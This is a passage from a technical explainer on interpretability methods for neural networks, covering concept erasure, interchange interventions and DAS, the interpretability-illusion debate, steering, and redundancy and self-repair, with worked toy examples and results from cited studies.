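where μ is the average activation, and Δμ and Σ_h are again the mean difference and the overall covariance. The expression in brackets is a single number, the reading of a linear probe. LEACE thus uses the probe to decide how much to subtract but subtracts it along the mean difference. Among all edits made up of a linear map and a constant shift that equalise the class means, LEACE changes the activations least, as measured by average squared distance.

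The table shows each method applied to the two-number example, with normally distributed noise of variance 4. The last column shows how well the best new linear probe still detects s.

| Edit | Activation afterwards | Output | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s + n, n) | s + 2n | 1.00 |
| Project out the first probe, (1, −1) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | s + 2n | 0.64 |
| Also project out the next probe, (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
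| Project out the mean difference, (1, 0) | (0, n) | n | 0.50 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 2n | 0.50 |

Only LEACE gives 2n. Its guarantee covers only linear probes, but the layers after the edit are nonlinear. If two classes have the same average but one is more spread out, a later layer could still distinguish them.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned removal into a general test of use in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). The method uses a linear probe to locate a property, removes the probe's directions, and measures how the model's performance changes (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*). Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT, using iterative nullspace projection to remove each property and measuring how well BERT then predicted words. They removed information about parts of speech (at two levels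 of detail), grammatical relations between words, types of named entities, and the beginnings and ends of phrases.

Removing a property with dozens of labels can mean removing hundreds of directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, which would hurt performance even if the model didn't use the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. As another control, they gave the model the correct labels after the removal and retrained the part of the model that used them. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is a likely cause of the damage.

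Removing information about parts of speech harmed word prediction far more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries made almost no difference, even though probes could identify the boundaries much more often than chance. Across the properties, a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much removal harmed word prediction. The comparison covered only six properties in one family of models, so it can't establish how weak the relationship is in general, but it shows that removing a property can have a negligible effect even when a probe decodes it accurately.

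The random control matches the number of directions removed but not how much they matter to the model in other ways. If the probe's directions carry more of the variation in the activations than the random ones, removing them is a larger edit. If they carry less, a small effect is unsurprising.

Wang and colleagues estimate how much a probe's directions matter without removing them. They measure how sensitive the model's next-word loss is to small changes along those directions, compared with random directions, and then subtract the same figure for a probe trained on random labels. They tried this for 12 linguistic properties in Pythia-1B, at every layer and at 19 points in training. From training step 64 onwards, the result was positive in 90% of cases, so the loss was usually more sensitive to the directions of real properties than to those of the control probes. But the measure covers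 only tiny changes, and other information along the same directions can also make the loss sensitive to them.

### Complete and selective removal

Canby and colleagues set out two requirements for an intervention of this kind in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). Removal should be complete, so that nothing of the target property remains, and selective, so that other properties survive intact. Selectivity here describes the edit, unlike the selectivity of a unit or the probe score that Hewitt and Liang defined with control tasks. Researchers can check both requirements with new probes trained after the removal. A probe for the target should do no better than chance, and probes for other properties should do as well as before.

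The removal should be both complete and selective. If it is incomplete and has no effect, the network may still be using what is left of the property. A large effect may come from the loss of something else the network used, if the removal was not selective. Canby and colleagues found that methods that removed more of the target property also disturbed other properties more.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that removal based on probes can fail both requirements at once. They prove that a probe is likely to use other features even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy, so the probe's direction is likely to be the wrong one to delete.

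A case with four equally common activations shows how this happens. The activations (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the property, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) do not. The first number is therefore positive exactly when the property is present. The second number is a separate feature that the network needs for its task. Suppose the probe is trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest activation. With weights (1, 0), which use only the first number, that distance is 1. With weights (1, 1), it is 1.41, so training produces those weights.

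Projecting out (1, 1) turns the four activations into (0, 0), (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2). The property is still obvious in the two nonzero activations, but the other two have lost the feature that the network needs. Another round of projection reduces all four to (0, 0). A network that never used the property would then fail its task, so the removal test would wrongly suggest that the network had used the property.

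LEACE does better on these four activations. It replaces each (h₁, h₂) with (−h₂, h₂), which preserves the second feature exactly and removes the property completely. It can do both because the feature and the property are uncorrelated here. Real properties are often correlated, as parts of speech are with word endings, and LEACE then has to remove the shared part too, since a linear probe could use it to detect the target property.

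### Depth and distance in nested brackets

In the workshop paper *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested removal on a task simple enough to specify completely. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Depth is the number of open brackets, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this sequence. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

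The models had two layers with one attention head each, and activations of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The standard task had 20 types of bracket and allowed a depth of up to 10, and four harder versions had up to 40 types and a depth of up to 18. Sharma and colleagues measured long-distance accuracy, or how often a model chose the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least 10 positions back. Every model scored above 98% on ordinary test data.

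In the standard model with 64 numbers per activation, a linear probe's predictions of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67. For distance, the correlation was 0.35, and the predictions had a larger squared error than always guessing the average. Both correlations fell on longer and deeper sequences. Depth was easier to decode on the harder tasks, where the probe explained 71% to 89% of its variance.

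Sharma and colleagues then removed the probes' directions by subtracting UUᵀh, as in nullspace projection. Removing depth from the models trained on the harder tasks did not reduce long-distance accuracy at all. The table shows how much accuracy the standard model lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they removed distance or random directions.

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Distance directions | Random directions |
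|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

For every number of directions tested, removing random ones did more damage than removing those that best encode distance. The few directions that best encode distance therefore seem to matter unusually little to the output, although removing 16 or more was damaging and the results varied widely.

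In a different intervention, Sharma and colleagues blocked only the second-layer attention head's connection from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. The head placed more than 98% of its weight on this connection in all four harder tasks, compared with less than 2% if it had spread its attention evenly. Blocking the connection reduced long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average, whereas blocking a random connection reduced it by 0.014.

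In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues conclude that the decoded directions take part in the routing, and that the attention mechanism probably uses them. This qualifies the abstract's contrast between information that is merely decodable and information that the model uses. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and it computes both vectors from the residual stream. When they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 directions removed, 0.816 with 16, and 0.890 with 32.

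The two results may differ because the edits were made in different places. Sharma and colleagues trained the depth and distance probes on the output of the final layer. If they also removed the directions there, as their description suggests, the head had already attended to the opening bracket, and the edit could affect only the output layer. Removing the same directions from the queries and keys acts earlier and can change where the head attends. However, they report no random control for the query and key edit, and the random removals in the table show that a model this small breaks easily.

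Another check raises doubts about whether the removals were complete. A probe on the residual stream could identify with 100% accuracy which bracket had to be closed next, but removing the probe's direction from the stream did much less damage than blocking the connection. Sharma and colleagues infer that the model uses this information in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the output layer reads only the residual stream, so the model cannot answer correctly unless the bracket's identity passes through it. Because this removal had little effect even though the model needs the information, the same method cannot provide strong evidence that depth and distance are unused.

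The choice of which behaviour to measure matters too. Long-distance accuracy measures whether the model picks the right type of closing bracket. In these sequences, depth also determines whether another bracket can open, because a sequence at its maximum depth has to close one first. A model could use depth to decide whether to open a bracket without any effect on long-distance accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues also trained the same architecture to make verbs agree with their subjects in simple template sentences. Blocking the connection from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the remaining run, the model also used the first layer, and it failed only when they blocked both connections. They present this as the same dissociation in natural language, but they do not report removing the unused variable, the number of distracting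 nouns. Their evidence about that variable comes from a probe, which failed on new kinds of sentences.

### A removal that made the fault worse

The removals discussed so far either harm performance or do nothing. The preprint *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a case where researchers might have expected removal to help. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Early in training, Pythia models tend to score the repeated name higher. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model scored the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

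One possible explanation is that the model detects the repetition and wrongly favours the name because of it. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the activation at the second "John" that separated repeated names from new ones. If this direction caused the fault, subtracting it should have improved the model's choices. The table shows the results, where the score gap is the average score of the correct name minus that of the repeated one.

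| Multiple of the direction subtracted | Accuracy | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.317 | −0.753 |
| 0.5 | 0.297 | −0.807 |
| 1 | 0.290 | −0.859 |
| 2 | 0.270 | −0.954 |
| 4 | 0.230 | −1.072 |

Subtracting the decoded direction made the model perform worse, and subtracting more of it increased the effect. Subtracting random directions, a direction at right angles to the decoded one, or a direction from a decoder trained on shuffled labels had almost no effect. This contrast is more convincing than any single result, because the test used only 300 prompts and the fall from 0.317 to 0.290 amounts to eight of them. The fall to 0.230 came from subtracting four times the direction, which may have pushed the activations outside their normal range. Dahiya and Blondin also fitted the direction to the same prompts they tested it on.

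Subtracting the direction changed the model's answers, so the direction was not epiphenomenal, but the effect was the opposite of what the explanation predicted. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that this direction is not what makes the model favour the repeated name. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that information about repetition is harmless, because subtracting a probe's direction can move the output the wrong way, as it does in the two-number example when the output is h₁ + 2h₂. Removing the difference between the average activations for repeated and new names, or erasing the property with LEACE, would have tested the explanation better.

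Something in the activation at the second "John" was hurting the model's performance at this stage. When Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the whole activation across three layers with random vectors of the same length, the score gap rose from −0.753 to 0.167, so the model preferred the correct name on average. At the end of training, the same edit lowered the gap from 3.790 to −0.336, which shows that the correct answer had come to depend on that activation.

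## Testing for use by replacing or adding to the internal state

When removing a property damages a network, it is often unclear whether the loss of that property caused the damage. Replacing a value allows a more specific test, because a claim about what a state holds also implies what the output should become. If a state holds one of two numbers that a network adds, changing that number from 2 to 7 should raise the output by exactly 5, which simply breaking the network would not do.

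### Swapping a variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests whether a network computes its output the way a causal model describes. The researcher first writes down the causal model, a simple account of the computation with named variables, and says which part of the network holds each variable. The network then runs on a base input and a source input. The researcher copies the state of the part said to hold a variable from the source run into the base run, and works out what the causal model would output for the base input if that variable had its value from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the causal model's.

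The adding network described earlier takes the digits i, j and k, and its first unit holds i + j. Suppose the claim is that the network adds k to this value to get its answer. The table shows the result of replacing the value with the one the unit has on the source input.

| Base input | Source input | Output the claim predicts | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 4) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 |
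| (1, 1, 7) | (0, 6, 2) | 6 + 7 = 13 | 9 |
| (5, 2, 0) | (3, 4, 8) | 7 + 0 = 7 | 7 |
| (4, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 5) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 |

The IIA is 25%, but the one match is not evidence for the claim, because i + j is 7 in both inputs and so the claim predicts no change. The IIA is zero on the pairs where the claim does predict a change. If the claim is instead that the second unit holds the total, the predicted outputs are 15, 8, 15 and 7, and the network produces all four.

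### Learning which direction to swap

A variable need not have a unit to itself. Suppose two units hold (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. Swapping either unit changes a mixture of p and q, but the direction (1, 1)/√2 reads p exactly, so a swap along that direction replaces p and leaves q alone. For a direction d of length 1, the swap turns the base activation h_b into

h′ = h_b + [d·(h_s − h_b)]d,

where h_s is the source activation.

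Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction. It starts with a random d, performs the swap on many pairs of inputs, and adjusts d by gradient descent until the patched outputs match the causal model's as closely as possible. Unlike a probe, DAS selects d for its effect on the output. The network's weights stay frozen. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. DAS can also learn several directions at once.

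### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the model trained only on lists of Othello moves, is probably the best-known case of a decoded state passing this kind of test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) picked a position and one square, then used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until their probe decoded a different disc on that square. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth because the layer after an edit could restore the old disc.

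Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues took the model's N highest-scoring moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 boards that can arise in play, the average fell from 2.68 errors per board for the model's unedited predictions to 0.12 after the edit. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

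This is better evidence than a shift towards one chosen word, because the edit has to produce the right set of moves under rules that nobody gave the model. The results on impossible boards also make it unlikely that the model was recalling games from training. But the last edit comes just before the output layer, where the activation must largely encode the moves themselves, so part of the effect may come from editing the answer directly.

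The probes in this experiment were nonlinear. Linear probes for a disc's colour got at least 20% of squares wrong. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work if discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could then change the predicted moves by adding a single direction to the activation.

### A swap that switches on a dormant pathway

A swap can succeed even if the network does not normally use the state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* using a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1.

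The first unit holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second unit could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input, so it is dormant. Only the third unit carries x to the output. In the table, the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so a swap that transfers x should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Part taken from the source run | Patched activation | Output |
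|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the direction in the last row changes the output, even though neither unit passes x to the output in an ordinary run. The value along this direction differs between the two runs because the disconnected unit holds x. To make up the difference, the swap moves the state along the whole direction, which also changes the dormant unit from 0 to 2. That unit has an output weight of 2, so the output rises by 4. By contrast, swapping the full values of both units leaves the output unchanged.

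Makelov and colleagues expected to find such directions in the MLPs of transformers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 numbers, but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. If one component passes a variable to another through the residual stream, an MLP between them also reads that variable and can hold it in the disconnected dimensions. Another direction in the MLP, even one that hardly varies in normal use, may be able to write the signal that the later component reads.

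Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task described earlier, where the correct answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to select the other name. The layer 8 MLP had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream. They then swapped the activation along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A successful swap should make the model prefer the repeated name.

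| Part swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

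A fall of 100% removes the preference, and a larger fall reverses it. Swapping the MLP direction removed nearly half of the preference, but swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on its disconnected part, as the dormant-pathway explanation predicts. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked about equally well. Later components as a group read every direction of the stream, so Makelov and colleagues used a weaker definition of "disconnected" there, counting a direction as disconnected if none of three heads known to matter for the task read it.

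When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. That direction is unlikely to reflect anything the MLP had learned. They also found directions in the MLPs of a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that changed its answers to factual questions, although swapping the whole MLP hidden layer had a negligible effect.

### The dispute over calling it an illusion

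In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, object to both the test and the word "illusion". Their main argument is that the test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the copying network, this direction is (0, 0, 1), the third unit, which carries the signal. It has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changes to the second and third units can cancel in the output. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along the remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the accepted direction appears illusory.

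The calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length, but the swap formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the accepted direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. Their broader complaint still holds, because the illusory direction also passes after rescaling. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects that output leaves the same line, (0, 2, 1). The test therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this example, though it may do better in an MLP with 768 outputs.

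They also argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. On this view, Makelov and colleagues found real but latent causal structure. The copying network can be described as computing x − x + x, where the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of axes is arbitrary in this small network. In a transformer, though, an equivalent change of axes would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They also consider it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains two working pathways that cancel exactly.

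Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Swapping the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of the original questions right. They routinely see much higher IIA in their own work, such as about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca, and regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. But even swapping the whole residual stream flipped only 54.8% of answers, and a component that supplies part of a signal can matter even if swapping it alone doesn't change the answer.

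The −8% figure is the most useful for judging whether the MLP passes on name position in an ordinary run. It comes from swapping everything the MLP computed, so it doesn't depend on a learned direction that could be disputed.

### Why a learned part can outdo the whole

The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, although it is only a part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a preprint, show that such results are common and can come from the way DAS is trained. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. For small changes, swapping the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, and swapping along d changes it by

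(w·d)(d·Δ).

If the directions are at right angles and together span the activation, their effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the copying network, the three directions have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which sum to 4.

The largest effect that any single direction can have is ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), which is about 8.3 in this example. Training with an objective that always rewards a larger effect would find the direction with this effect and change the output from 1 to about 9.3, far above the 5 that the source input produces. The larger effect would not show that this direction isolates x better than the third unit does.

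Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how far DAS exceeds the effect of replacing the input. They used the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a standard DAS direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the review did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. Deeper inside the networks, standard DAS also found effects where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

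Makelov and colleagues used an objective that also rewarded larger effects, which may explain why their residual-stream direction scored 140.7% while the whole stream scored 123.6%. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can fail to show this kind of excess because it measures only whether an answer flips, not how far the output moves.

### Activations that no input would produce

Every ordinary activation of the copying network has the form (x, 0, x). The illusory swap produced (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the set that inputs of the intended class naturally produce. The second unit fits their definition of a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given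 context but influences behaviour under an intervention.

Divergence alone is not a reason to reject an experiment. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but the swap changes the output through the normal pathway. The mismatch is harmless because the output does not depend on the first unit.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence from pernicious divergence, in which an intervention produces the expected behaviour through a hidden pathway. Their work leaves open how to tell the two apart in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). Telling them apart is difficult because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

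Researchers can at least measure how far an edit moved the activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and added noise in Gemma 3. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Natural activations at the same positions mostly had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The edits moved the activation about as far at the neighbouring token as at the token under study, but their effects on the model's stated confidence differed markedly, so general disruption probably does not explain those effects.

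A high cosine similarity between the original and edited activations does not rule out a hidden pathway. If an edit is at right angles to the original activation and a tenth as long, the cosine similarity is still 0.995. Such an edit could still have a large effect if it lies along a dormant direction to which the output is very sensitive.

### What steering leaves open

In steering, the experimenter chooses how much to change the internal state, so the result doesn't depend on how much that state normally varies. In the copying network, adding 2 to the dormant unit raises the output by 4, but setting the unit to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Steering can therefore change the output through a unit that is unnecessary for every input the network receives.

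In a linear network with output w·h, steering by an amount α along d changes the output by α(w·d), while projecting d out changes it by −(w·d)(d·h). A direction that is weakly connected to the output can therefore steer it if α is large, even though removing the direction has little effect. For example, x can be decoded almost perfectly from the direction (10, 1, 0)/√101 in the copying network. With an input of 5, steering by 25 along this direction doubles the output to about 10, but projecting it out lowers the output only to about 4. A researcher who tested only detection and steering would probably conclude that the network relies on this direction.

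A removal test would correct that conclusion, so it is worth running one before treating a safety probe as a means of control. But removal can also activate a dormant pathway, which makes an unnecessary direction look completely necessary. With an input of 5, projecting out (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0, even though deleting both of the direction's units leaves the output at 5.

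Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used both steering and removal to study the language in which a model writes. At each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav took the principal component (one of the main directions of variation) that best separated English sentences from Chinese ones. Steering an English prompt along this axis at layer 18 of 24 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random pushes of the same length. Steering along the axis was therefore enough to change the language, although the push in this comparison was five times as long as the average difference between the two languages.

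Removing the axis gave a different result, which depended on the layer. With Chinese prompts, 89.0% of the output characters were normally Chinese. This did not change when Srivastav removed the axis at early or middle layers, but removing it at the final layer reduced the figure to 17.6%, and the model mostly switched to English. In the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B, removing it at the final layer reduced the figure from 93.4% to 26%.

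Srivastav suggests that the models encode language in several places, so removing one direction is not enough. This would explain the null results in the earlier layers even if the models use the information there. The final-layer result shows that something on the axis affects the output, but that layer is also fragile, because steering there often made the model repeat itself.

Further training can change whether a network uses a representation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), one of its language models, reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Changes in feature activation were therefore not enough to explain changes in behaviour. A direction that passed steering and removal tests before post-training may need testing again afterwards, even if a probe can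 still decode it accurately.

### A necessary state that does not carry over

A state can be necessary for a behaviour, contain a readable property, and still not contribute to the behaviour through that property. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for such states in the attention heads of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

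For example, deleting the five heads in Qwen2.5-7B that matter most for adding and subtracting times made correct answers to such questions about 6.5 times less probable, compared with at most 1.6 times for other kinds of question. Across the models and tasks, simple probes on such groups of heads identified the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy. When Quirke deleted the leading head and then restored its normal activation while the model read the question, 82% of the damage disappeared.

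Quirke then tested whether the model uses the head's output to determine which operation to perform. If it does, moving the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question should make the model add. The swap made the addition answer about 3.4 times more probable. But in a matched control, an activation from another subtraction question made that answer about 3.8 times more probable. The apparent transfer of addition was therefore a transfer of general information about the prompt.

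The head is in the model's first layer, so it works only from the vectors for individual tokens. It may supply something basic that later layers need to process the question, and the operation may be readable from it simply because the question contains a word such as "after" or "before". The head's state is not epiphenomenal for this task, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the head's information about the operation.

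Quirke reports a comparable repair for eight heads and groups of heads, none of which passed the transfer test. The preprint covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it is unclear whether the method could have detected a successful transfer. A known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified something else. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, a transfer overrode the instruction in only one of three training runs. Quirke therefore does not claim that the models lack a state for the chosen operation. Such a state may be in the MLPs, or in a combination of heads that the experiment never moved together.

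## How a missing effect can be misread

Quirke's swaps between attention heads did not transfer the operation, but it was unclear whether the experiment could have detected a transfer. The same doubt applies to every null result, because a state can matter to a network even if changing it leaves the output the same. The network may hold a second copy of the information, or later layers may compensate for the change. The edit may also be incomplete, in the wrong place or never applied, and the outcome measure may be too coarse to show its effect.

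### A second copy of the information

The earlier network outputs the larger of two units, max(a, b). Suppose both units equal 1 when an input has some property and 0 when it doesn't. The table shows what happens on an input that has the property.

| Units set to 0 | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who removed one unit at a time would see no effect either time and might conclude that the network ignores the property, although the output depends only on that property. Adding the property would reveal the dependence, because both units are 0 on an input without it, and setting either to 1 changes the output to 1. If the network output the smaller of the two values instead of the larger, removing either unit would change the output, but adding the property to only one unit would not. It is therefore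 worth testing both removal and addition.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Both are problems for the view that an effect would not have happened without its cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about pre-emption led David Lewis to revise his 1973 version of that view. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research has inherited the problem because most of its causal methods rely on the same idea.

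As an example of pre-emption, suppose b becomes 1 only if the property is present and a is 0. In an ordinary run, a is 1 and b is 0. Removing a switches b on, so the output stays at 1, and removing b changes nothing because it is already 0. In the preprint *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that measurements of individual units in the intact network cannot always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant unit. In both networks, we can reveal a's effect by holding b at 0 and then removing a, which changes the output from 1 to 0.

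GPT-2 small does something similar on the Mary-and-John task. Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for the correct name, but when Gong and colleagues removed them, the score gap between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads, identified in earlier research, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together reduced the gap by 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from removing each group alone. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but froze the backups at their ordinary outputs, the gap fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to change.

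### A copy that the probe does not read

A second copy can also mislead an experimenter who uses a probe to guide an edit. If an activation holds the same information twice, the probe may read one copy while the network uses the other. The edit then reverses the probe's reading without changing the output.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for duplicated information in BERT by estimating how much each half of an activation, and the whole, carries about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and the whole only 2.7. If the halves had carried different information, the whole would have carried at least 4.8.

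They therefore applied dropout to each probe's input during training, so the probe could not rely on a single copy of the information. To test whether the model used grammatical information, they took questions such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" and adjusted the activations until the probe decoded one grammatical structure or the other. Earlier work had found no sign that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used this information. In that model, ordinary probes again gave small or erratic effects, but dropout probes shifted the answers more strongly in the expected direction.

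Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting grammar, so accuracy does not explain their larger effects. They may alter more of the activation than ordinary probes do, but general damage to it would not explain why the two structures shifted the answer in opposite directions. Probe quality also mattered, since the effect of one kind of ordinary probe shrank when Tucker and colleagues trained it for 30 passes through the data, as in the earlier work, instead of up to 100.

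### Later layers that compensate

Self-repair happens when later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. Researchers usually measure it against the earlier component's direct effect, which is how much that component adds to a token's score if everything after it stays fixed.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. At middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. (The paper's 92% figure for layer 23 is the share of variance explained by compensation, not the share of the score restored.) Part of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's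 top-ranked token and now lowered it less. Chinchilla repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested as the source of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models while they read general text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair makes up the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The proportion of the direct effect it restored varied widely between heads and between tokens, and sometimes exceeded 100%, so removing the head improved the prediction.

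Normalisation is one reason that removing a head can change the output by less than the head contributed. Before the output layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the correct token scores 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this figure as rough.

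The other cause they identify is a small number of neurons that partly cancel the head's effect. If a head adds x to a score and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The small effect of removal is accurate here, because the head's net contribution in an ordinary run is also 0.3x. Removal is misleading when a backup takes over only after the head is gone.

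In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) try to determine which of these is more common. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed the values of these neurons in steps, from the ordinary value to the value for the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of later units. These contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas those of a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these gave the verdict more support as the signal from the neurons weakened.

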